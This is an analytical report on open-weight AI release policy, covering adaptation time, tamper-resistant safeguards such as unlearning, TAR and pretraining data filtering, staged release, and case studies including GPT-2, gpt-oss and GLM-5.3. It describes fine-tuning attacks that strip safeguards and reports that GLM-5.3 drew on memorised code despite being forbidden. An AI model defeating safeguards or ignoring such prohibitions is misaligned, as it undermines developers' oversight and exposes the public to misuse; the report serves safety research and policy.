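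### Buying time to prepare

A safety margin can also be a period of time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between learning that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare.

Toner notes that training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. She observes that a task often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Limiting who can build the best models may be feasible, because few people can afford to build them. But permanently keeping a fixed ability, such as help with a known virus, away from everyone would mean monitoring more people and more ordinary computers every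 year.

She compares this with a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would suspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner therefore wants to delay the spread of dangerous abilities for a limited time and use that time well. Developers can lengthen this buffer by holding back the weights for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting a dangerous ability earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

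Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this preparation "adaptation": reducing the expected harm from an ability once it has spread to a given extent. For cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests extra login checks, networks divided so that an intruder cannot reach everything, and offline backups. For biological attacks, it lists screening of synthetic DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, and stocks of vaccines and medical equipment. In the worked example, successful preparation would raise the level of unacceptable harm above 100.

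### Is the present lag long enough?

The lag between hosted and open-weight models roughly indicates how much time defenders have. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months on cyber tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in early November, so defenders had four or five months between the two releases.

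The danger can grow even if the gap stays the same, because open-weight models keep becoming more capable. Neither of those models completed AISI's hardest network, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two hosted OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten it. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will probably match them in the first half of 2027.

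Whether a few months is enough depends on what defenders need to do. A browser maker can fix a flaw in that time, but a hospital with old equipment that no longer receives updates may need years to replace it. Building up vaccine production or protecting a power grid takes much longer than the present lag.

Defenders may have more time when researchers can see an ability coming. Toner judged in 2025 that developers could already foresee models helping novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun before any company released a model that clearly could do this. The extra time helps only if people use it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that efforts to build resilience were uneven and largely untested, with tens of millions of dollars promised by industry-linked programmes.

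Resilience is also hard to judge in advance because sectors depend on one another. The report cites New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still late because damaged road and rail links kept airline staff from getting to work. A well-protected hospital could likewise fail if an attack cut off its electricity or its suppliers.

A buffer can also end early. If thieves copied the weights of a leading hosted model, its abilities could spread at once without any safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but called it doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Toner adds that a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking.

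The present lag is probably long enough for companies that act quickly to prevent much of the harm from flaws in well-maintained software. It is too short for slower defences, and a developer about to publish a model with such abilities should not treat it as a substitute for a margin in capability. A developer acting alone can lengthen the lag only if its model is ahead of every other open-weight model.

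### What too wide a margin costs

A very low limit would also do harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only risk, not the benefits of a release or the harm of withholding it. Some of those benefits are safety benefits. If thousands of services depend on one company's model, a single fault can affect all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws affected computers everywhere because so many used similar chips. Open-weight models let organisations use a wider variety of models. They also let scientists repeat an experiment after a company has retired its hosted version.

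Nobody has a good estimate of what these benefits are worth. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that there is little research on open-weight AI itself. The software figure suggests that unnecessary restriction could cost a lot, but it doesn't show how much.

A wide margin also has a bigger downside when only careful developers keep it. If a company that tests its models thoroughly withholds one, and a less careful competitor releases something similar, the public faces the same danger from a less thoroughly tested model.

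Governments could try to make everyone comply, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas there is no comparable material to control once a model's weights are public.

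These drawbacks are a reason to limit large margins to a narrow set of risks. A developer can require a model to fall far short of dangerous biological skills while accepting a much smaller margin for faults that waste a user's time. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach those of the best models available.

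## Can protection be built into the weights themselves?

A developer whose model was hard to modify could accept a smaller safety margin. In the worked example above, the margin between the limit for an open-weight model and the level of unacceptable harm was 45 points, and 15 of those were for modification. Only protection in the weights can reduce those 15 points, because the weights are the only part of the product that every user must keep.

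*Position* (2026) argues that limiting a model's abilities should be a separate goal from teaching it good values. It lists three places where a developer can apply limits: the training data, the training process and the system around the finished model. Only limits applied in the first two are built into the weights.

### Refusing, forgetting or never learning

A developer that does not want its model to help with biological weapons has three options. It can train the model to refuse, try to remove the relevant knowledge after training (unlearning), or keep it out of the training data.

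Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper, often in only a few training steps, each of which is a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. In one method, circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name "representation rerouting", the developer trains the model so that text on a dangerous subject scrambles its internal activity, while harmless text produces the usual pattern. The model then does little better than chance on questions about the subject. But in those tests, a little further training brought most of the knowledge back. Tse and colleagues conclude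 that unlearning hides dangerous knowledge rather than removing it, citing a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

Knowledge that a model never learned cannot come back this way. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training begins. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may then have to start again.

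### Training a model to resist tampering

Before researchers had much evidence on filtering, some tried to make unlearning last. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied the best-known attempt, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

TAR rehearses the attack during training. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning. It then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, checks how much dangerous knowledge the attacked copy has recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times. In simplified form, the training for biology tried to minimise

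4 × (knowledge recovered after a simulated attack) + 1 × (damage to ordinary skills)

They then attacked the finished model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Dangerous biology before attack | Dangerous biology after attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 71% | 71% |
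| Best of four other unlearning methods | 66% | 30% | 61% |
| TAR | 55% | 28% | 35% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

TAR kept far more of its protection than the alternatives, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 12 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

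The original version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and the revised version claims hundreds. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the method independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model five times each, using the original code and changing only the random order of the training examples. The model initially scored about 25% on the biology questions. For each attack, the best of the five runs raised the score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

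The results Tamirisa and colleagues reported fell within the range of these runs, so they had not misreported anything. But an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, which makes an average a poor measure of protection.

Qi and colleagues also found damage that the first tests had missed. The model's score on school-level maths problems fell from 74% to about 5%, and its score on a programming test fell from 55% to 21%. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" An earlier TAR model had scored about as well as chance on questions about dangerous biology, but it scored above 45% when the team put the same questions in the model's usual chat format, so some of the apparent forgetting was due to the original test's format.

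Later methods have not clearly done better. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by others. Part of that gap comes from the different units, since 10,000 examples take only about 300 steps at 32 examples per step. Defences that last longer have tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

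### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, got much further by filtering the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data unfiltered for one model, and for the others they removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

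Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small language model that the team trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology.

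The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model, because the more computationally demanding check runs on so few documents. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data, which certainly included a lot of harmless science. The team trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount.

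The standard test of dangerous biology knowledge is multiple-choice, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and showed no overall loss on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge outside biology.

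The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subjects. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas defences added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Filtering was also harder to undo by accident. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

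O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a model could use dangerous information that it had never learned. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well, so a filtered model connected to a search engine or a folder of downloaded papers could still help with a subject that its developer had left out of its training data.

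It is unclear how much this weakens the protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text can also read it without a model. But a novice who can't understand a technical paper might be able to if a model explains it. On the other hand, human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical material, and models with expert knowledge may likewise be better at this than models without it. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had compared large models in this way.

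The team also added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

These models were weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the standard biology test, and never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. The experiment shows that a small model's lack of knowledge can be durable, but a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the science it does have.

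### Weaker results elsewhere

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained medium-sized models from scratch. Filtering reduced the score on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%.

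The reported 33% reduction is correct, but it is relative to the model's score above chance. Guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points more than that, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The other two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. The filtered model kept its general knowledge and its skill at writing and programming, but the results for maths are less certain.

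Chen and colleagues tested several filters on documents that a language model had written for the purpose, and the best one identified them almost perfectly. When they added that filter as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of dangerous material than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. For the model they finally chose, they used only a filter that required less computation.

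Chen and colleagues did not test whether filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning, and they list it as a question for later research, although Tse and colleagues cite their experiment among studies showing that resistance. Most of the direct evidence for durability comes from *Deep Ignorance*.

OpenAI also filtered some biological material from the training data of gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that this was ineffective. They think success may depend on details of the method. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it, so outsiders cannot tell what went wrong. OpenAI's model was also far larger than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and the company had trained the modified version to search the web. Either difference could have helped the model make up for the missing material.

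### Putting dangerous skills in a part that stays behind

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a vaccine laboratory gets the same restricted model as everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way around this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small module of extra weights for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights update as usual. When it trains on text about viruses, it can still use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training mainly updates the virus module. Knowledge about viruses therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, each with a different combination of subjects.

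A developer could then publish the weights without the sensitive modules and run the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories. It would have to guard the modules as closely as the weights of a hosted model.

Roland and colleagues tested the idea at three scales. They first trained a 26-million-weight model on children's stories and could switch off topics such as aliens. They then trained an 800-million-weight model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject. When fine-tuned on the missing subjects, GRAM models resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data, while a model that had gone through unlearning recovered the knowledge almost completely.

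The third experiment used seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Without their virology module, larger models fell further behind complete models of the same size and recovered less through fine-tuning. This is encouraging, since nobody had established whether such protection would grow or shrink with size. But in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones, and how much harm a model can do depends on its absolute ability.

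GRAM also worked well with imperfect labels, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words correctly. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, GRAM still separated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did, because unlabeled text about viruses still tended to train the virus module.

gpt-oss-120b is more than twenty times larger than the largest GRAM model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text on each subject, not whether they could carry out a task, and had not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions.

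### Locks and encryption

A developer could also try to control where a model runs. A hardware lock makes the weights work only on approved chips, which check the model before running it. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data, so people could download an encrypted model but would still need the developer to encrypt each request.

Hardware locks and encryption would both give the developer back some of the control it loses at release, but they would take away the independence that makes people want open weights. Casper and colleagues say that neither would count as an open-weight release in the usual sense. Both are also far from practical. Hardware locks need specialised chips that many developers and users could not afford, and current encryption methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest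 open-weight models have. Casper and colleagues expect both to be useful in niche applications at best.

### Several safeguards in one set of weights

Since no single method is reliable, developers might combine several that fail independently. Refusal training and unlearning are a poor combination because fine-tuning can defeat both. Filtering the training data is more independent, since someone who trains away a filtered model's refusals gets a model that complies with harmful requests but still lacks the knowledge to fulfill them.

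O'Brien and colleagues tested this by adding circuit breaking to their filtered models.

| What the attacker does | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model on dangerous text | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Gives the model dangerous text with each question | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Does both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit breaking each cover a gap that the other leaves open, although they look redundant in the first two rows. Only circuit breaking stops the model from using text that someone gives it. Once fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, filtering cannot provide that protection, so circuit breaking, the weaker safeguard, is a single point of failure.

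Safeguards in the same weights can also interfere with each other. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, the Llama model complied with 4% of the harmful requests before TAR and 19% afterwards, although TAR was meant to make the model safer. Training it to forget biology had apparently weakened its refusals on other subjects, which makes TAR a questionable backup for those refusals.

Combining safeguards is still worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted several kinds of attack better than either did alone, and many people who misuse models will not try every attack. But a developer should not multiply the failure rates of two safeguards as if they were independent, because the same skilled people may be able to defeat both.

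### Raising the cost of misuse

According to Casper and colleagues, someone can undo the safeguards in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A developer can at most hope to make this too difficult to be worthwhile. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A "TL-15" rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that burglars can never open it. Qi and colleagues want developers to describe safeguards in the same way, by stating which attacks a safeguard resists and for how long.

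By that standard, even the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are not many. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200. Larger models would cost more per step to attack, but it is uncertain how many steps would be needed.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that training for longer would add little to an attacker's costs, but they think good data may be a bigger obstacle. The documents they used and the accompanying test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins written for research. An attacker who wanted to teach a model about real weapons would need genuinely dangerous material and enough expertise to recognise it. Nobody has measured how much of this material they would need.

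A cost of that size would stop most individuals, but not a group with at least $1 million for computing alone, like the one OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss. The protection would also last only until somebody paid the cost and shared the result. The same dataset could then help restore the knowledge to the next filtered model.

Making safeguards harder to remove can still delay attackers. If a safeguard takes six months to overcome, defenders have six more months to prepare, which may be as valuable as the present lag between hosted and open-weight models. Filtering also prevents some harm outright, because anyone who asks a dangerous question of a copy that hasn't been retrained gets a poor answer.

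In the worked example, a developer with strong evidence that its filtering lasts could reasonably subtract less than 15 points for modification. It should be more careful about reducing the 20 points for better tools and methods, because search tools can give a filtered model the information it lacks, and they will probably improve during the two years the allowance covers.

### Skills that are hard to separate

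Filtering seems to work best for specialised facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, and less well for behaviour. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and that it may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

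Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic within one. But a broad filter is also worse for honest users. Chen and colleagues found that when they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. A medical researcher might have to give a filtered model papers that would have been in an unfiltered model's training data, though the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that supplying them would often work.

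Dangerous skills are harder to remove in cybersecurity than in biology, because attack and defence use much the same knowledge. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model that is good at writing software has to be good at finding mistakes in it. Removing every document about hacking from the training data might leave most of the skill in place. General weaknesses held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests, and developers are trying to fix those weaknesses to make models better at other tasks.

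The existing experiments do not settle the question. TAR kept scores on cybersecurity questions near chance after most attacks, and GRAM could isolate cybersecurity text in a model with 800 million weights. Neither team tested whether its model could break into a computer. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

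Attackers can also give a model much of what it needs for a cyberattack. GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from security fixes that were already public. A model that had never read about the underlying flaws could have built the same attacks if it was given those fixes and was good at programming.

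## What does releasing in stages achieve if the last stage cannot be undone?

Safeguards in the weights can delay misuse but cannot reliably prevent it, so a developer needs to learn as much as possible while it still has the model on its own servers. Staged release is one way to do this. The developer gives access to a few people first, then to more people or in more powerful forms, and decides at each step whether to continue, wait or stop.

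### The steps between closed and open

In 2023 Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, placed AI releases on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Five practical steps matter most for a developer that may eventually publish a model's weights.

| Step | What people can do | What the developer can learn | Can the developer withdraw access? |
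|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers | Examine the model before launch | Dangerous abilities and faults that specialists know to look for | Yes |
| Monitored hosted access | Send requests | How the public uses the model, and which tricks get round its refusals | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own versions on the provider's servers | What people want to change, and which abilities training brings out | Yes |
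| Gated download | Run and change the weights, after the developer approves their application | Whatever the recipients choose to report | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Open weights | Run and change the weights without asking anyone | Whatever outsiders publish or investigators discover | No |

Even a gated download, which gives the weights only to approved applicants, gives up the ability to recall the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files online for anyone to copy. A developer considering a gated download should assume that the weights will become public and judge the model on that basis.

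Casper and colleagues describe another possible step, in which users run part of a model on their own devices while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. The developer could still cut off access, but the two parts have to exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which slows it down. Researchers also do not yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

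The order of the steps is only a rough guide to how many people can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a model available from making it accessible. It estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least $200,000 of graphics chips, whereas a simple website lets people with few computer skills use a hosted model. Launching a hosted model may therefore reach more would-be misusers than releasing the weights of a very large model does at first.

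### What the earlier steps cannot show

Monitored access shows what people do when they know a company may be watching. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a stage would usually let customers train on any data, to see realistic misuse, and that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. This seems optimistic, because someone planning a crime would rather not leave a record with a company that could report it. If the company has announced that it will release the weights in two weeks, that person can wait and use the model without being monitored.

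A quiet trial is therefore better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse. It would probably have exposed a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which appeared in ordinary conversations within days. But it cannot show what people will do with modified copies after years of sharing improvements, because that happens only once the weights are public.

### Giving each stage a job

In July 2026 Thinking Machines published a proposal for staged release that gives each stage its own purpose. Trusted defenders would use the hosted model early, to find weaknesses and fix them. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it into their own tools, as the winning team did with a model in a US government contest for finding and repairing software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would study the model's internal workings. The public would get monitored access before any weights were released, so the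 company could look for patterns of misuse.

At each point, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so the process might not end in open weights. The company could keep a model hosted for as long as the evidence was against publishing its weights, and could reconsider if defences improved.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning because it sells such a service, Tinker, but the case for this step is reasonable. Customers can adapt the model to their own work, and the provider can still watch for misuse and revoke access. However, Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning brings out hidden knowledge much more effectively than prompts do, so this step carries more risk than ordinary hosted access.

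The proposal leaves the hardest decisions for a later document, including what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should pause progress, and how to measure whether society is ready. It acknowledges that defenders prepare by working with capable models, but that each extension of access may let in people who would misuse them too. Stages also have to move fairly quickly, or defenders will be learning about a model that others have already overtaken.

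### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. If a company floods a valley for a dam, nobody can restore the valley after learning that it was more valuable than expected, but if the company waits, it can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher showed that being able to act on new information has value even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's version.

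An invented example shows how this applies to weights. Suppose releasing a model brings benefits worth 100, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and will cause harm of 600. Releasing it now is worth

100 − (0.10 × 600) = 40

This is more than zero, so a developer choosing between releasing today and never releasing would publish. But suppose it can first run a trial stage that costs 10 and always reveals a dangerous model, which it would then withhold. Nine times out of ten it releases a safe model, so waiting is worth

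(0.90 × 100) − 10 = 80

A real trial will miss some dangers. If it reveals a share *d* of dangerous models, the value of waiting is the benefit from the models released, minus the harm from the dangerous ones it missed, minus the cost of the trial:

100 × (1 − 0.1*d*) − 60 × (1 − *d*) − 10 = 30 + 50*d*

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 40 |
| Wait, with a trial that reveals every dangerous model | 80 |
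| Wait, with a trial that reveals half of them | 55 |
| Wait, with a trial that reveals 20% of them | 40 |
| Wait, with a trial that reveals none of them | 30 |
| Release now, if a recall could cut the harm to 60 | 94 |

Below 20%, waiting is not worthwhile. However long a stage lasts, its value depends on what the developer can learn from it and whether the developer is willing to act on that. False alarms reduce this value. If the trial also led the developer to withhold one safe model in ten, every figure for waiting would fall by 9.

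The last row shows that waiting would be a mistake if the model could be recalled, because even a dangerous model would bring benefits of 100 and harm of 60. A company can therefore sensibly test a model less before launching it as a hosted service than before releasing its weights.

Waiting can also reduce the harm itself if defenders use the time to prepare. In this example, a stage from which the developer learned nothing would still be worthwhile if preparation reduced the harm from 600 to less than 500.

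Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting is strongest when information arrives whether or not anyone builds the dam. Later economists pointed out that it weakens when people can learn only by going ahead. Some facts about open-weight models emerge only after a release, but a developer can discover some of them by publishing a weaker model first.

### GPT-2 and releasing by size

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February, it published a version with 124 million weights but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases, but each earlier one risked the misuse of a weaker model than the next.

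The nine months of staged release produced some evidence about the model's risks. In surveys, readers found text from the larger versions somewhat more credible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman, who then worked at OpenAI, led the report on these findings.

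OpenAI had learned something about how people used the smaller versions without supervision, which it could not have learned from a hosted trial. But some misuse could have gone unnoticed, and smaller versions give little warning of a danger that appears only in the largest.

In August 2019, before the last stage, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-weight model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. After that, withholding the original protected the public much less.

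### OpenAI's delays in 2025

OpenAI twice postponed the release of gpt-oss, its next major open-weight language model. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved it to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On 11 July, with the release planned for the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. One reason he gave was that published weights cannot be recalled. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, together with the worst-case tests by Wallace and colleagues.

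The public could not use a hosted version of gpt-oss during the delay, so only OpenAI's staff and the experts it chose could use the extra time to look for problems. Altman said in July that he was unsure how long the work would take. Without a new date to meet, OpenAI could more easily have extended the delay if the results had been bad.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

The fullest recent example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai launched it as a hosted model on 14 August 2026, through a subscription service for programmers, and promised to release the weights within two weeks (SiliconANGLE, *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades*, 2026). The company said it wanted to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly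 given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the concern to cyber skills that grew faster than the company expected. This was only partly surprising, since Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's ability to turn those flaws into attacks exceeded the company's goals. The model card's scores are consistent with that account.

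| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's scores itself. GLM-5.3's lead over Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym is about 11 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be chance. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 at building attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

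Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, and all its gains came from further training, which raised the ExploitBench score from 24% to 54% in two months. A group with similar skill and computing power could in principle have started from the published weights and secretly made a comparable improvement. Few misusers have such resources, but the example shows how much a developer can underestimate the capabilities that further training could add to its published weights.

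### What happened in the two weeks

During the hosted stage, Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and planned to limit its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen describe three protections: systems that screened risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training could remain part of the model once its weights were published. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model after publication.

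Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. It had released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, only one day earlier, which left far too little time to learn from it as OpenAI had learned from the smaller versions of GPT-2.

The licence lets almost anyone use, change and sell the larger model. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, points out an unusual condition: a company that sells access to the model, and whose group earns more than $10 billion in a year, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The review could improve safety on a few very large cloud platforms, which together may serve many people, but the condition doesn't apply to smaller resellers or people who run the model privately.

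The hardware needed was a more immediate obstacle to private use, but other people soon reduced it. The full weights take up 1,508 GB. On the day of release, the company Unsloth began publishing compressed versions. The smallest takes up 217 GB but gives noticeably worse answers. Cornelißen calculates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could just hold a medium-sized version. He thinks the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggested, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already pay for a hosted model. But he accepts that no provider can block someone who runs their own copy.

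Nobody outside Z.ai can tell what changed during the two weeks. The model card published with the weights gives the same cyber scores as on launch day. It does not describe what the safety evaluation found, what Z.ai altered as a result, or what finding would have stopped the release. Z.ai may well have strengthened the model's refusals, but it published no comparison of the model before and after.

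### What outsiders could check, and when

Outsiders learned much more once they had the weights, but by then their findings could no longer affect the decision to release them. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the release. It judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind leading US systems. Later that month, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that fairly simple methods could usually get past the model's safeguards.

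In October, the security company Irregular, which does not compete with Z.ai, published its own tests of the official GLM-5.3 weights. The model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The lack of refusals suggests that training the model to reject malicious tasks had little effect here, though Z.ai also meant it to help with authorised security tests, and the simulations may have looked like those.

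Irregular also found a reason to be careful with scores for finding flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source programs, and in about 80% of the successful attempts it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. For comparison, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten attacks in a similar but not identical set.

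A hosted stage can give outsiders a chance to test a model before its weights are released, as happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

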